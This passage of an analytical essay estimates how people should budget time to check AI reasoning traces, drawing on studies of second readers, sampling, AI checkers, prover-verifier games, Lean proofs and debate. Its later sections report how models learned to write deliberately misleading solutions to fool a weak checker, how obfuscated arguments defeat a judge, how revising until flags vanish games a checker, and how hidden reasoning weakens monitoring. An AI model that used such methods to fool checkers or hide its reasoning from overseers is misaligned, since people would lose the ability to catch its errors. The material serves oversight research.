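Nobody will know V exactly, but the checking time depends on its logarithm, so doubling V adds only 2.8 minutes. The checking time depends on the error share in the same way, and it is safer to guess that share too high than too low. Compared with the best plan, a team that plans for 0.5% when the true share is 5% doesn't check at all and loses $26.79 per trace, while a team that plans for 5% when the true share is 0.5% loses $5.61.

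Checking also limits how much time AI can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. Lijo calculates that reviewing all of GPT-5's work would limit the speed-up to 3.6-fold, even if the work were flawless.

### What the formula leaves out

The assumption that readers have a constant chance per minute of finding an error is doubtful, because they first have to understand the problem. This start-up time adds to the checking time, so checking is worthwhile only if it saves more than the extra minutes cost. At a 1% error share, checking saves $1.23 per trace before start-up time is counted, and 75 seconds of start-up would cancel that saving. At 5% it saves $26.79, so a few minutes of start-up make little difference.

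A reader who goes through a trace once from top to bottom may find errors at a steady rate until the end and none after that. If so, the best plan is to read the whole trace or none of it. For a 40-step trace that takes 500 seconds to read, with readers who locate 66% of errors, reading is worthwhile only if the error share is above about 1.3%. At an error share of 5%, the reader should therefore spend the full 500 seconds, which is close to the nine minutes the formula gives. At 1%, the reader should skip the trace, although the formula gives nearly three minutes.

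Direct evidence about the curve is scarce. Lijo had an AI reviewer check nine figures in AI-written company briefs, counting each lookup of a financial statement line as one unit of effort. With 1, 3 and 9 lookups, the reviewer caught 32%, 48% and 100% of the planted errors. An exponential curve fitted slightly better than a straight line, though a real exponential would never reach 100%. When 30% of drafts were faulty but the reviewer was told 3% were, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when it was told the true rate. The reviewer's instructions listed the costs of checking and of missing an error, so the result is weak evidence of how people would behave.

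The formula also leaves out the cost of false alarms. If readers object to 8% of sound traces and each objection takes 20 minutes to settle, false alarms cost about $1.50 per trace. That is more than checking saves when 1% of traces contain an error.

If readers stop at the first error, the best time limit at a 5% error share rises from 9.2 to 9.4 minutes, while the average reading time falls slightly, to 9.1 minutes. Stopping there matters more if traces often contain several errors, because the reader may send a trace back for repair with the other errors still in it.

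The values of c and T should also come from readers doing ordinary work, with some of the timing done late in a session, when they are tired. Errors are rarer in ordinary work than in a balanced test, and by the earlier calculation this could lower c from 0.8 to 0.46. If it did, the share of traces that pass with an error would rise from 1.4% to 3.1%. The reading time given by the formula would fall from nine minutes to seven, because more time can't make up for errors that readers no longer recognise or report.

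### Whether to pay for a second reader

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, students who read plain text failed to locate 33.9% of the errors. If two such readers missed errors independently, both would miss only 11.5% (0.339²), so the second reader would remove two-thirds of the misses. The second reader would help less if a fifth of the errors were impossible for anyone to find. Each reader would then miss 17.4% of the findable errors, and both would miss 3.0% of them. Together they would miss about 22% of all errors (20% + 80% × 3.0%), which is one-third fewer than a single reader misses.

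No study has measured this overlap for people reading AI reasoning, but several have measured it in other kinds of work. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists had each read without knowing the other's verdict. The first reader found 616 of 866 cancers. The second found 82 of the 250 that the first had missed, or 33%. If the two readers' misses were independent, the second would be expected to find about 71% of those 250.

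Some of the other 168 cancers may not have been visible at the time, since 162 of them were found between screenings. That could explain part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it. If the two readers were equally good and their misses were independent, only about 13 of the 168 would have been visible.

In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008), 34 students working alone corrected 58% of the 42 errors planted in a spreadsheet. Pooled results for every possible group of three students averaged 81%. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes two similar experiments, one by Panko on spreadsheets and one by Johnson and Tjahjono on program code. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* summarises a randomised trial in which researchers screening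 abstracts for literature reviews did much better.

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. The final column gives the share of errors that would have to be undetectable to all readers to explain the result, if readers were equally good at finding errors and otherwise independent.

| Material | Readers | Missed by one | Missed by all | Expected if independent | Invisible share |
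|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 2 | 13% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Mammograms | 2 | 29% | 19% | 8% | 18% |
| Spreadsheet, Bishop and McDaid | 3 | 42% | 19% | 7% | 17% |
| Spreadsheet, Panko | 3 | 37% | 17% | 5% | 16% |
| Program code | 3 | 77% | 56% | 46% | 45% |

Real errors don't divide neatly into visible and invisible, and a range from easy to hard would produce the same pattern. Some of the overlap in Bishop and McDaid's experiment came from spelling mistakes and other clerical errors, which participants showed little interest in correcting. Still, until a team has measured its own share of invisible errors, it can reasonably plan for about a fifth. The team can measure this share by having two readers separately check work containing the same planted errors, then counting how many both miss.

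In the budget formula's example with a 5% error share, the first reader stops after 9.2 minutes because further searching would cost more than it saves. Paying for a second reader with the same blind spots would gain nothing, because that reader would only continue the same search. If the second reader's blind spots are unrelated to the first's, having that reader search for 4.1 minutes would halve the share of traces that pass with an error, from 1.4% to 0.7%, and save about $3 per trace.

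It therefore makes sense to choose a second reader who differs from the first. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, compared ways of adding readers across 106,093 mammograms. One radiologist found 63.9% of cancers. Adding a second radiologist raised that to 68.8%, while adding two radiographers, who take the X-rays, instead raised it to 75.2%. All four together found 76.9%.

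Part of the radiographers' advantage came from objecting more often. Adding them raised the share of women sent for further tests from 1.24% to 1.96%, compared with 1.39% for a second radiologist. The second radiologist could also see the first one's opinion, which may have made their opinions more alike.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found a similar variety among AI reviewers of scientific papers. The correlation between the planted errors that two of the best systems caught was only 0.27, and it was close to zero for errors in citations and numbers.

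Someone also has to decide what happens when two readers disagree. Accepting an objection from either reader catches the most errors but adds false alarms. In the study by Coolen and colleagues, the second reader found 82 extra cancers but raised 530 extra false alarms. A third reader can settle some disputes. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a set of AI solutions to logic and science problems, three annotators identified the first wrong step and could read one another's reasons when they disagreed, but the project still discarded about 15% of solutions. A firm can't discard a customer's case, so it needs someone with the authority to make the final decision.

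Some traces may need only one reader. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* tested rules under which one person could reject an abstract if it failed on several grounds or on one objective ground. The rules kept 98% to 100% of the relevant studies. For AI traces, the equivalent would be to have one reader check calculations and two check matters of judgement, though nobody has tested that split.

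### Checking a sample

A team often has fewer hours than the formula recommends. Suppose it has 50 hours for 1,000 traces, with c and T as before. The table shows the share of all errors that readers find:

| Plan | No start-up time | Two minutes of start-up per trace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes on every trace | 42% | 18% |
| 5.4 minutes on 556 traces | 33% | 25% |
| 9.2 minutes on 326 traces | 23% | 22% |

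If checkers need no start-up time, their first minutes on each trace are the most productive, so the best plan is to spread the hours over every trace. If they need two minutes of start-up, the best of the three plans is to check about half the traces properly, and the worst is to look quickly at all of them.

Readers who can't finish a trace should start where errors usually first appear. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of AI agents and found that in half of them the fault first appeared within the first 18% of the run. But an AI annotated those runs, and errors in the *Hard2Verify* proofs tended to come later, so a team should look at its own past errors before deciding which parts of a trace to check first.

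Random sampling catches errors only in proportion to the number of traces read. Its main use is to find out which kinds of work need full checking. Yang and colleagues used it this way in their project that timed undergraduates on 864 competition proofs. They wanted labels for more than 20,000 training examples and did not have the resources to read them all.

Instead, three AI models judged each proof, five times in all, and the team kept only the proofs on which all five verdicts agreed. It then divided the proofs into slices. Each slice combined one source of problems, one way of prompting and one AI model that wrote the proofs, on the theory that proofs produced in the same way tend to fail in the same way. People checked a growing sample from each slice:

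| Round | Share of the slice checked so far | Agreement with the AI verdicts needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 75% |
| 2 | 1% | 80% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 90% |

Every audited slice had at least 30 checked proofs, and a slice that failed any round was dropped entirely. Of 30 slices, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%.

The audit took under 100 hours. Yang and colleagues compare this with at least 1,200 hours for reading everything, a 12-fold saving. That comparison is generous because about 5,800 of the 20,904 examples were official solutions, marked student work and variants of it, or deliberately worthless proofs. The paper optimistically assumes 50 hours per 1,000 examples, about half the time per proof that the 864 proofs took. At that rate, reading the other 15,076 examples would have taken about 750 hours, so the saving is still large, between seven- and eightfold.

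The method suits training data better than approvals. An average disagreement of 5.7% would mean roughly 860 doubtful labels among those 15,076 proofs, and a slice that only just passed could be much worse. By the paper's calculation, 27 agreements in 30 checks show with 90% confidence only that the true agreement rate is above 79.1%. The 5.7% average is also slightly too low, because the same checks were used to select the slices and to measure them. The team could discard every proof on which the AI judges disagreed, but a firm using the method for approvals would have to send those to a person.

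A firm could still group traces by type of task, check 30 or more from each group, and withdraw automatic approval from any group with too many errors. Passing should count for little by itself, because a group with an error rate of almost 10% could show no errors in 30 checks.

### Sending the riskiest traces to people

A team that can tell risky traces from safe ones should spend more time on each risky one. Suppose 1,000 traces contain 50 errors, and a warning sign flags 200 traces that contain 34 of those errors. The formula gives 14.1 minutes to each flagged trace and 5.5 minutes to each of the others, for a total of 121 hours. Readers would find 36 errors, the same number they would find in 154 hours if every trace got equal time.

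Disagreement between AI judges might be a sign that a trace needs more human checking. *AudioProcessBench* had two AI models label each trace, then spot-checked those on which the models fully agreed. Where the models differed slightly, two people labelled every trace and a third settled any dispute. Full agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct, though. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which had several language models classify administrative texts, treats their agreement as useful evidence that still needs a human-labelled sample to anchor it.

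Another possible sign is the AI system's own confidence. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each of 16 AI systems gave an answer and a confidence rating, and answers with ratings below a threshold would go to a clinician. The team chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

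GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the same target of 76% accuracy after review, people had to check 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's ratings were better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Using the ratings to choose which answers people checked gave a final accuracy of 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5, compared with about 80% and 78% if they had checked the same number of answers at random.

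No clinician reviewed anything in this experiment. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review would produce the right answer 90% of the time, which is optimistic given how often people miss errors elsewhere. They calculated that the plans would still qualify with success rates as low as 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. A team with weaker reviewers would have to send them more cases, or might find that no threshold works.

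The gap of nearly ten points is also less precise than it looks, because a threshold can only fall between the confidence values a system uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values, and it could meet the target only if people reviewed everything. Two other systems were equally accurate, but the one with better ratings needed 61.9% review, mainly because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target, while the other needed 33.9%.

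The target was low. Among the answers that nobody would have reviewed, about 22% of GPT-5.4's and 16% of Sonnet 5's were wrong, so confidence ratings of this quality don't justify skipping checks where a missed error would have serious consequences.

Checking only flagged cases can be worthwhile even when errors are very rare. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, AI software compared its own findings with radiologists' reports on 25,104 X-rays and disagreed with 5,289 of the reports. A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements found 47 relevant missed findings, and the hospitals confirmed 35 of them. The 47 are 0.2% of all the X-rays but 0.9% of the flagged ones. With the invented costs used above, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 0.5%, so a team would check the flagged cases and skip the rest.

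The radiologist did not review the other 19,815 X-rays, so we can't tell from the study how many missed findings they contained. A team that relies on any warning sign should also have people read a random sample of the unflagged traces to find out which errors go unflagged.

The audit sample has to be large before it can justify leaving a group of traces unchecked. By the rule Lijo uses, a team needs 598 traces in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error share is below 0.5%. The rule assumes that auditors catch every error. If they can catch only 80%, the team needs 748 traces in a row with no error found. The team also has to start again whenever a new version of the AI system replaces the one it audited.

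## Making the reasoning cheaper to check

Besides budgeting how long people spend on a trace, a team can reduce how much they have to read. It can split the reasoning into self-contained modules, train the model to write for a weaker reader, have another model mark the suspect steps, or have a computer check a formal proof. The methods that remove the most reading tend to work on the narrowest range of tasks.

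### AI checkers that mark suspect steps

An *AI checker* is a model that marks suspect steps for a human reader. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed users of reasoning models, also built a checker called ReasonDiag. It splits a trace into sentences and sets aside those that make no checkable claim, such as "Let us consider this approach". A language model then picks out the earlier sentences that each remaining sentence depends on. ReasonDiag searches the web for evidence about factual claims and translates inferences into formulas for Z3, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Readers see suspect steps in red, with lines to the later steps that rely on them.

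A mathematics student used ReasonDiag to check a 97-step trace of a digit puzzle. She started at the final answer, which the tool had marked as depending on an earlier error, and followed the red line back to a step where the model should have borrowed one from the thousands digit but never reduced that digit.

Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, about 90 per trace. It flagged 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5, when simply told to judge each sentence, caught fewer errors (66%), but 43% of its flags were right. ReasonDiag's high share of false flags is partly deliberate. It flags a claim when the web evidence is missing or conflicting, and Z3 rejects any inference with an unstated assumption, even though such assumptions are very common in ordinary writing. Chen and colleagues argue that a false flag gives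 the reader one extra check, while a missed error can force them to recheck the whole trace.

To see what that trade is worth, suppose a trace has 90 checkable steps and five errors. Suppose also that the reader recognises 66% of the errors in the steps they check, as the students in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues did with plain text:

| Steps the reader checks | Number of steps | Errors found |
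|---|---|---|
| All of them | 90 | 66% |
| Only those ReasonDiag flags | 13 | 53% |
| Only those the plain GPT-5 prompt flags | 8 | 43% |

A reader who checks only the steps ReasonDiag flags finds four-fifths as many errors as one who checks every step, while checking about a seventh of the steps. The actual reduction in work is smaller, because the reader also has to look at the premises of each flagged step. Checking only the flags is still useful for a team that can't read everything, but it is a poor choice where a missed error would be very harmful.

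The flags are much less useful for deciding which traces to read. In this example, ReasonDiag wrongly flags 9 of the 85 sound steps. At that rate, a trace of 90 sound steps would get nearly ten flags. In a trace with one error, only about one flag in 13 would be correct. Readers who keep finding no error in the flagged steps may start to dismiss the flags, just as people become reluctant to report rare targets.

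It is unknown whether ReasonDiag saves people time, because the study reported no checking times and had no plain-text group for comparison. Sixteen people used it on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. One participant said that working out why a step was wrong still took a "fair amount of reasoning", and another couldn't tell which steps the lines connected when there were many lines.

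Most of the controlled evidence on people working with AI critiques is old. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI reported that model-written critiques helped people reading summaries find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In McAleese and colleagues' 2024 study of faulty code, people working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer unfounded complaints. Both studies used models that are now far out of date, and neither reports how long people take to check a long reasoning trace.

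A more recent experiment is less encouraging, although its task was labelling rather than finding errors. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on which readers can reasonably disagree, and some of them saw a model's suggested labels. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and pulled their labels towards the model's. Using the assisted labels as the answer key inflated a model's score on some labels by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A team that judges its AI checker by the verdicts of readers who saw its flags will overrate the checker in the same way, so the team needs some verdicts from readers who didn't see the flags.

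Readers should also look for errors the checker didn't flag, because people and models tend to find different ones. *ELABORATION* (2025), a study of programming contests, reports this for GPT-4 Turbo, an old model that caught 40% of the bugs and was correct in 23% of its reports. Newer models do better, but they still missed many of the omissions in the experiment by Park and colleagues. A checker can also become less reliable once the writer learns what it looks for. According to *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), a checker trained on one collection of reasoning may fail on proofs edited in response to its feedback. A firm would be making such edits if it let its AI system revise a trace until the flags disappeared.

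### Reasoning in modules that state their premises

Much of the work in checking a long trace is finding the links between each step and the earlier ones it relies on. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, propose a format that supplies those links. A *pseudo-formal proof* is a set of modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. Step 2 of the bakery trace would look roughly like this:

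- Premises: the bakery baked 84 rolls (module 1) and threw away 9 (the problem).
- Conclusion: 65 rolls are left.
- Argument: 84 − 9 = 65.

A reader can reject this module without looking at any other. The format might also make omissions easier to notice than in running text, although this is untested. For example, a reader might notice that the ingredients were missing if the last module concluded that the profit was £45 but listed only the sales among its premises.

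Barkallah and colleagues tested a method in which a model translates a finished proof into modules and then checks each one separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. Another call to the model decides which of the reported problems matter. One olympiad solution proved that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The checker caught the difference when the earlier result was written out as a premise beside the lemma.

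On the olympiad-level proofs of *Hard2Verify*, the model found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, with or without the modules, but it raised 28% fewer false flags with them. Research mathematics was harder. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. The modules helped, but the method still missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs. On 16 AI-written proofs from the second batch of First Proof, a single run with the modules found 66% of the 24 errors that referees had identified, compared with 54% without them, a difference of about three errors.

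The rewriting seems to help by itself. On the olympiad proofs, a model that read the whole translated proof at once still did better than one that read the original. But a translation, like any change of display, can fix or introduce a mistake without the reader noticing, so the method includes an optional comparison with the original.

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, has a model write out every step of a proof in more detail instead of asking it to spot errors. The model must also name the source of everything a step uses, whether that is the proof itself, outside literature or routine background knowledge. A step stays open until the model has supported every outside result with a proof or a precise citation. The model may call a step flawed only if it can state exactly what is false. If it stops making progress, it rejects the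 proof.

Sun tested this on 21 proofs from First Proof's first batch. A rejection of a flawed proof counted only if the model also identified a faulty step. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Method | Sound proofs accepted, of 11 | Flawed proofs rejected, of 10 | Total, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4 reads the whole proof, with orders to be strict | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
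| Codex 5.4 judges one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4 writes out every step | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Writing out every step caught all ten flawed proofs, one more than judging one sentence at a time, but it also wrongly rejected one more sound proof, so it was no more accurate overall. The three wrong rejections happened because the proofs relied on unstated conventions. In one case, specialists assume that certain numbers on the diagonal of a matrix are positive, although the literal definition allows zeros. A team could avoid some of these rejections by giving the checker written rules on what a proof may leave out.

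Leaked answers may have affected the results, since the proofs and expert comments were public. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed that the model had accessed that material. But Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly after a single instruction to find flaws or gaps, and Sun suspects that it may have been trained on discussions of the proofs.

Both papers measured machine checkers, so the gain for people is unknown. Sun's method produces far more text than the original proof, and people would save time only if they could skip the steps the model had closed. Suppose a team accepted every proof the checker passed and had people read the rest. If 100 of 1,000 proofs were flawed and Sun's rates held, people would read about 345. The test included only 11 sound proofs, so the true number could be anywhere from about 150 to 650. The checker caught all ten flawed proofs in the test,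 but that result is also compatible with a miss rate of 26%, so as many as 26 of the 100 flawed proofs might pass without anyone reading them.

### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Developers can also train a model to write checkable reasoning from the start, instead of using a translator on existing reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why that might be necessary. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school word problems and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions became largely unintelligible.

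As a remedy, the team set up a game between a large model and a much smaller checker, built with roughly a thousandth of the computing power. The large model was rewarded for solutions that the checker rated as convincing, which had to be right when it played a helpful role and wrong when it played a sneaky one. After each round, the team trained a new checker on solutions from all the rounds so far. The sneaky solutions became subtler. In one late example, the model gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its solution had two flatmates buying four gallons of paint when three would have been enough.

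Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 paid contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Half the solutions were right and half were wrong, and the contractors gave 15,983 verdicts in all. The limit was deliberately tight. Zhou's students took 65 seconds on similar problems, and the instructions warned the contractors that they might not be able to read everything. As the model was trained longer for right answers alone, the contractors became slower and less accurate. With solutions from the helpful role, they became faster and more accurate from round to round, until they did as well as they had with the model's original, readable style.

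The experiment is still valuable because it measured people directly, but some choices make the readers look better than they were. The published times cover only correct verdicts, and the team dropped four contractors who did no better than chance. It also left out problems that a model always or never solved. The evidence that the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have improved or tired in that time.

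Training for readable solutions made the model less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. The model trained with the game got about 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for the model trained only for right answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other*, people made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging solutions from the second model. If that ratio applies to missed errors, readers would miss about the same number of wrong answers from either model. In 1,000 problems, they would face 400 wrong answers from the first model and 200 from the second, but miss about half as large a share of the first model's.

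Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the legibility tax by training one model to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a checkable form without changing the answer. The translated solutions were 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and only 22.3% for a model trained with a version of the 2024 method. Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test people, but they did observe that the translations became shorter and more structured. Because the translator is meant to keep every answer, it also keeps the wrong ones, which were 43% of the total here, so the method helps only if readers can catch these more easily in the translated form.

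Without such training, better models don't reliably write more useful reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two weak models the opening parts of 84,396 traces by 12 stronger models and recorded how often the weak models could finish the problem. Traces by more accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, ranked eleventh of 12 for how much its traces helped. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the four most accurate models and wrote the traces that helped most.

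Helpful traces were often long. Three of the models whose traces ranked in the top five wrote about 3,800 to 4,800 tokens per problem. At three-quarters of a word per token and 200 words a minute, that is 14 to 18 minutes of reading. Gemma-3-12B's traces take under three minutes to read but ranked seventh. The extra reading time isn't a problem for a weak model, but a person with a deadline might do better with the shorter trace, so a ranking by weak models may not carry over to human readers.

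### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof removes nearly all of this reading. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was written with Anthropic's model Claude and is 17 million lines long. At 200 lines an hour, the recommended pace for reviewing software, one person would need 85,000 hours to read it, or more than 40 years of full-time work.

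Nobody had to. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks:

1. The statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
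4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it.

Only the first check depends on human judgement about mathematics. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge could not have worded the statement to suit the proof, because the statement already existed. The article credits the four checks to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had published them nine days earlier for use on AI-written proofs.

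The computer check was quick. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists one independent kernel that accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because an author who slips in an extra assumption can prove almost anything. People had much less to check. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim and the rest support it. Those two files rely on definitions in Mathlib, which people also need to check, but experts had already checked them and can reuse them for the next proof.

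Formal proof rules out wrong steps, but people still have to check the statement being proved for omissions, which are easy to miss even though the statement is short. If someone wrote the bakery problem in Lean and left out the cost of the ingredients, the kernel would accept a valid proof that the profit is £45. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, a proof that the billing program met its specification would have exposed the mishandled refunds only if the specification covered refunds.

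A proof can be certified without anyone understanding it. KIberblick reported that nobody understood this one yet, two days after its release. This is a problem for readers who want to adapt the argument or learn from it, though not for those who only need to know whether the result is true.

Earlier in 2026, Barkallah and colleagues wrote that turning research mathematics into formal proofs could take experts months or years, even with AI assistance, and that the formal libraries were far from complete. The Riemann proof suggests that the effort required is falling fast in mathematics. It will fall more slowly for a diagnosis or a hiring decision, because there is no agreed formal definition of a correct one.

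### Flaws that nobody can locate

All the methods that rely on ordinary language assume that somebody can find the wrong step, or at least recognise it when a checker points to it, but this isn't always possible. For example, a quick calculation can prove that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose a model argues that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into a million ranges and stating that each range contains no factor. At least one of these statements must be false, but nobody knows a practical way to tell which without finding a factor, and for some numbers of that size nobody can find one.

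Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. In debate, the method they were studying, one model argues for an answer, another attacks the weakest step, and a person judges only that step. This would save much reading if the attacker could always find the flaw. With an obfuscated argument, an honest attacker can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. The judge must either accept that objection, and so accept it against long, sound arguments too, or reject it and let the false argument win.

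Tests of debate had mixed results even without deliberate obfuscation. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which debate did not make time-limited human judges more accurate, and a 2023 experiment in which debate worked better than a single adviser who argued for the wrong side half the time. *Neural interactive proofs* describes an experiment in which AI judges also did better with debate than with a single adviser, but gained relatively little compared with working alone.

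In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply called prover-estimator debate. The second model gives a probability that each part of the argument is true, instead of having to name the flaw. The first model must then pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If the first model hides a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself, it can't gain from it. They proved that honest play wins under certain conditions, one of which is that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The million-range argument fails that condition because a one-in-a-million doubt about each range is enough to overturn the conclusion. This is a mathematical result about ideal players, so it gives no estimate of how many errors a human judge would catch.

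A team with a deadline does best to treat an argument like this as unchecked. The reader can ask for a shorter argument or one that a computer can verify. More reading time won't help if finding the flaw is as hard as solving the problem.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Models are also writing down less of what they do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, the limit had been problems that take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take about 40 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that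 make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening.

This makes traces shorter but no quicker to check. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a trace's *legibility*, whether a person can follow it, from its *coverage*, whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A trace that skips 40 minutes of work can still be legible, but a reader has to redo that work or take the result on trust. An estimate of checking time based on the number of steps would count the gap as one step.

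Developers have some influence over how easy a model's reasoning is to check. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that training models to solve problems sometimes made their written reasoning a better guide to their answers, depending on how varied the training data was. They also found that better problem-solving did not by itself make models more transparent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect the readability of reasoning, because that readability might not last.

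Missing reasoning affects formal proofs least, because the kernel can check the finished proof regardless of how the model found it. AI checkers and modules depend on what the model has written. A translator can fill a gap with its own steps, as Weber's mathematicians did when they read students' proofs, but the reader is then checking the translator's argument, and the model may have reached its answer another way.
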